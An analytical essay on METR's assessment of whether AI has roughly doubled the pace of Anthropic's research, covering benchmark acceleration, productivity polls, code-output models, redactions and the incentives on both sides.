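Staff at AI companies know about models that nobody outside has tested. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that these models' scores don't fit the view that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at its old rate. Someone who saw only the public models' scores could reach that view.

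Staff also know how much compute each model took to train, which experiments failed and what the company plans to train next. Todd, working from outside, had possible explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores that included luck and an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A one-off increase in compute would bring some future progress forward without changing the long-run rate. Todd couldn't check whether this had happened, but anyone with Anthropic's compute records could.

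Insiders can also see how much AI helps with AI research. This matters more for a forecast than any single model's score, because that help could change the rate of progress.

### How AI could change its own rate of progress

If AI makes researchers faster, they build a better model sooner, and that model makes them faster still. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy improvements. Suppose a company takes 12 months to gain ten points on a capability index, and each ten-point gain makes its research 1.4 times as fast. The table shows how long each further ten points would take, depending on how much more work each step needs than the one before.

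| Extra work at each step | First ten points | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 60% | 12 months | 13.7 | 15.7 | 17.9 |

AI is equally helpful in all three rows, but progress speeds up in one, stays steady in another and slows down in the third. So evidence that AI helps researchers is not enough to predict an acceleration. A single measured doubling doesn't show that a second will follow either, since the rate could rise once and then stay constant.

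Before seeing the evidence, METR had reason to doubt that Anthropic's overall progress had sped up much. Because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on compute, a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What METR did and found

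Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, measures of code output, and forecasts of how a future model would score. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met the METR team often to go through the data.

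METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Taking all the evidence together, METR estimated that the rate was "around twice" the earlier one and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

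METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It checked this directly using Anthropic's records of the compute used in each kind of training. Compute was still contributing to progress, but an input that grows at its old pace can't easily explain why progress sped up. The finding covers only the compute used to train models, not the compute used to run AI agents that help with research.

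According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If progress has doubled in speed and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI mostly assisted researchers rather than doing research on its own, but METR saw some signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more.

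METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, a slowdown in algorithmic improvement, or too little computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a major bottleneck. But its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic gave it more detail, so it isn't confident that it found them all.

### How the estimate could be wrong

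The AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can mark, and progress on less clearly defined work could be much slower. A later METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), supports this concern. It updated METR's time-horizon measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which public models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because a large part of research is choosing what to test and recognising good arguments.

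The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic's earlier figures suggest that the AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before October 2025, and 1.9 times that rate is about 29 points a year. If temporary problems had held Anthropic back from a normal rate of 20 points a year, 29 points would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate. METR also says it may have given too little weight to causes of progress unrelated to AI.

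It also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled, but they still disagreed with each other.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe in general terms which conclusions relied on the missing material. Even with that material, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

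### Why the twelvefold gain is weak evidence

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model in October estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. A 2025 METR trial found that programmers who believed AI had made them faster had actually been slower with it.

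Even if every answer were accurate, the company would not develop models 12 times as fast. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, of which staff spend six working and six waiting for training runs and experiments. If the work goes 12 times as fast, it takes half a month, and the whole project takes six and a half months, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Making the staff 100 times as productive would raise the speed-up only to about 2 times.

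People may also count work they would otherwise have skipped. In a 2025 study of 132 of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help consisted of tasks nobody would have done without it, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Some of these tasks may have been valuable, but people would probably have done them anyway if they had considered them more important than their other work.

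The same employees might underestimate AI if a survey's wording encouraged it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written that spring, criticised the survey in detail.

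The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so estimates of 1% and 45% would have been recorded as the same answer. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them about their responses, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

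METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based this less on the survey than on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and let respondents answer with any percentage. It also suggested tracking quantities that don't depend on anyone's impressions, such as algorithmic efficiency.

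### A calculation from code output

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its projects as in 2024. The company called this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the increase implies for research as a whole.

His simplest model comes from economics, where it is known as a Cobb-Douglas function. It treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning and talking to colleagues. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, code output has risen by a factor *M*, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then their total output rises by:

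*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83, so researchers would be almost three times as productive, not eight times.

This model assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. Once AI makes code quick to write, researchers will spend less time on it if extra code is of little use without more thinking, and more time if code can replace much of the other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with an adjustable "elasticity", which is low in the first case and high in the second.

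| Elasticity | Increase in code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. Researchers who now spend less of their time coding could have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. Those who now spend more of their time coding needed a smaller speed-up to produce the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

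The result is much more sensitive to *β*, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median value that people he asked considered reasonable. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the same formula gives 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before and after AI.

The calculation also treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and Kwa says his colleagues at METR now produce a lot of code that is barely worth having. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added about 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers the gain to about 2. But AI probably also helps with some work other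 than coding, which would raise the gain. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

AI progress also depends on compute, so it speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed grows with the 0.55 power of staff productivity if compute stays the same. Under that rule, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up progress by about 1.8 times, and making them 3.5 times as productive would double it. A twelvefold productivity gain would speed it up almost fourfold. METR's measurement is therefore easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate than with the Slack polls, though the rule is only a guess.

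An experiment would avoid most of these assumptions. On November 30, METR described a pilot in which it randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same research task. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster. A larger trial could measure how much a newer model adds without participants estimating their own productivity or choosing their own tasks, but it would show much less about research that takes months.

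### Research led by Claude

Anthropic also has an index of the share of its research that Claude leads, which was 26% in August 2026. An increase in this share doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is replacing researchers. If people lead 74 projects, as they did before, and Claude leads another 26 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, the index is 26%. The company's progress would then depend on how useful the additional projects are. An index that counts projects also gives a week of tidying up the same weight as a new training method.

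Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data on AI research, Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. If "leading" means a share above 50%, a steady rise in log-odds from 26% to 50% by June 2027 would bring the share to only about 65% by December. Nearly full automation by then would require the rise to speed up greatly, or the last tasks to be much easier to automate than the earlier ones usually are.

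### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is accelerating research inside companies, it might also be producing more discoveries outside them. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes of pace in about 20 public records, using AI agents to collect and analyse the data.

The clearest acceleration was in the discovery of security flaws. People reported 6 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by early August. Reports for the download tool cURL rose from 9 to 36 in less than half a year. AI found, or probably found, most of the additional flaws in both. Reports of flaws that attackers had used rose much more slowly, perhaps because attacks often come months after a flaw becomes known.

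METR found a likely but less certain acceleration in mathematics. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is weak evidence of their value. The study came out before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of the autumn, so its cautious conclusion about mathematics is out of date.

The results for algorithms are the most relevant to Anthropic and the hardest to explain. METR examined seven long-running efforts to make programs more efficient, and none showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has kept improving by about 50 Elo points a year. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI contributed five improvements, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress.

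AI may help less with this kind of work than AI companies believe. Or companies may be making such discoveries and keeping them secret, which METR considers quite plausible. Some companies also limit how much their public models help with frontier AI development, so outsiders might not get the same benefit. Spending may matter too, since people have paid for a great deal of AI time to look for security flaws. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right, but the record is a reason not to assume that whatever is happening at Anthropic is happening in every field.

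### Interests on both sides

Insiders have the best information, but they also have an interest in how others interpret it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work, and rapid progress may appeal to investors. A company can also benefit from reporting slower progress. In Anthropic's safety policy, AI doubling the pace of progress is an important threshold, so an estimate above it could create obligations that one just below it would not.

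In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 doesn't matter to a forecaster, particularly with so much uncertainty, so "about 2" would have been a better description than "not yet 2".

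METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which nobody could have discovered without access to the private version.

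METR has some interests of its own. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and it can't do this kind of work unless they allow it. In the spring, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic has since accepted conclusions less favourable than its own, which is some evidence that METR is free to disagree with it.

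### What outsiders would need

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding scores, dates and survey questions, which reveal much less about how to build a model.

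According to figures that Jared Kaplan published in December, the AECI rose by 16.4 points between Fable 5, released in June, and Anthropic's best internal model in November. Over five months, that is about 39 points a year, or 2.5 times the earlier rate of 15.5, assuming the scale has stayed the same. But this calculation compares one model's release date with another's internal date. If Fable 5 had been ready two months before its release, the rate would be about 28 points a year, or 1.8 times the earlier rate. Outsiders could calculate the acceleration properly if Anthropic published each model's score and the date it finished training.

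Testing whether AI caused the acceleration would also require a rough figure for the compute behind each model, the number of researchers, and the company's spending on AI agents. Testing whether the acceleration extends beyond tidy tasks would require separate scores for the different kinds of work in the AECI. Companies could publish all the responses to their staff surveys without names, and define what counts as research led by AI.

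Some evidence will remain too sensitive to publish, but a second group of assessors could study the same records without seeing METR's conclusions. If they also estimated about 2, the result would depend less on one team's judgement. Anthropic also gave METR forecasts of a future model's scores. It could give such forecasts to an outside body before training begins, then publish them with the actual scores once the model is no longer new. After several models, anyone could see how well insiders predict their own progress.
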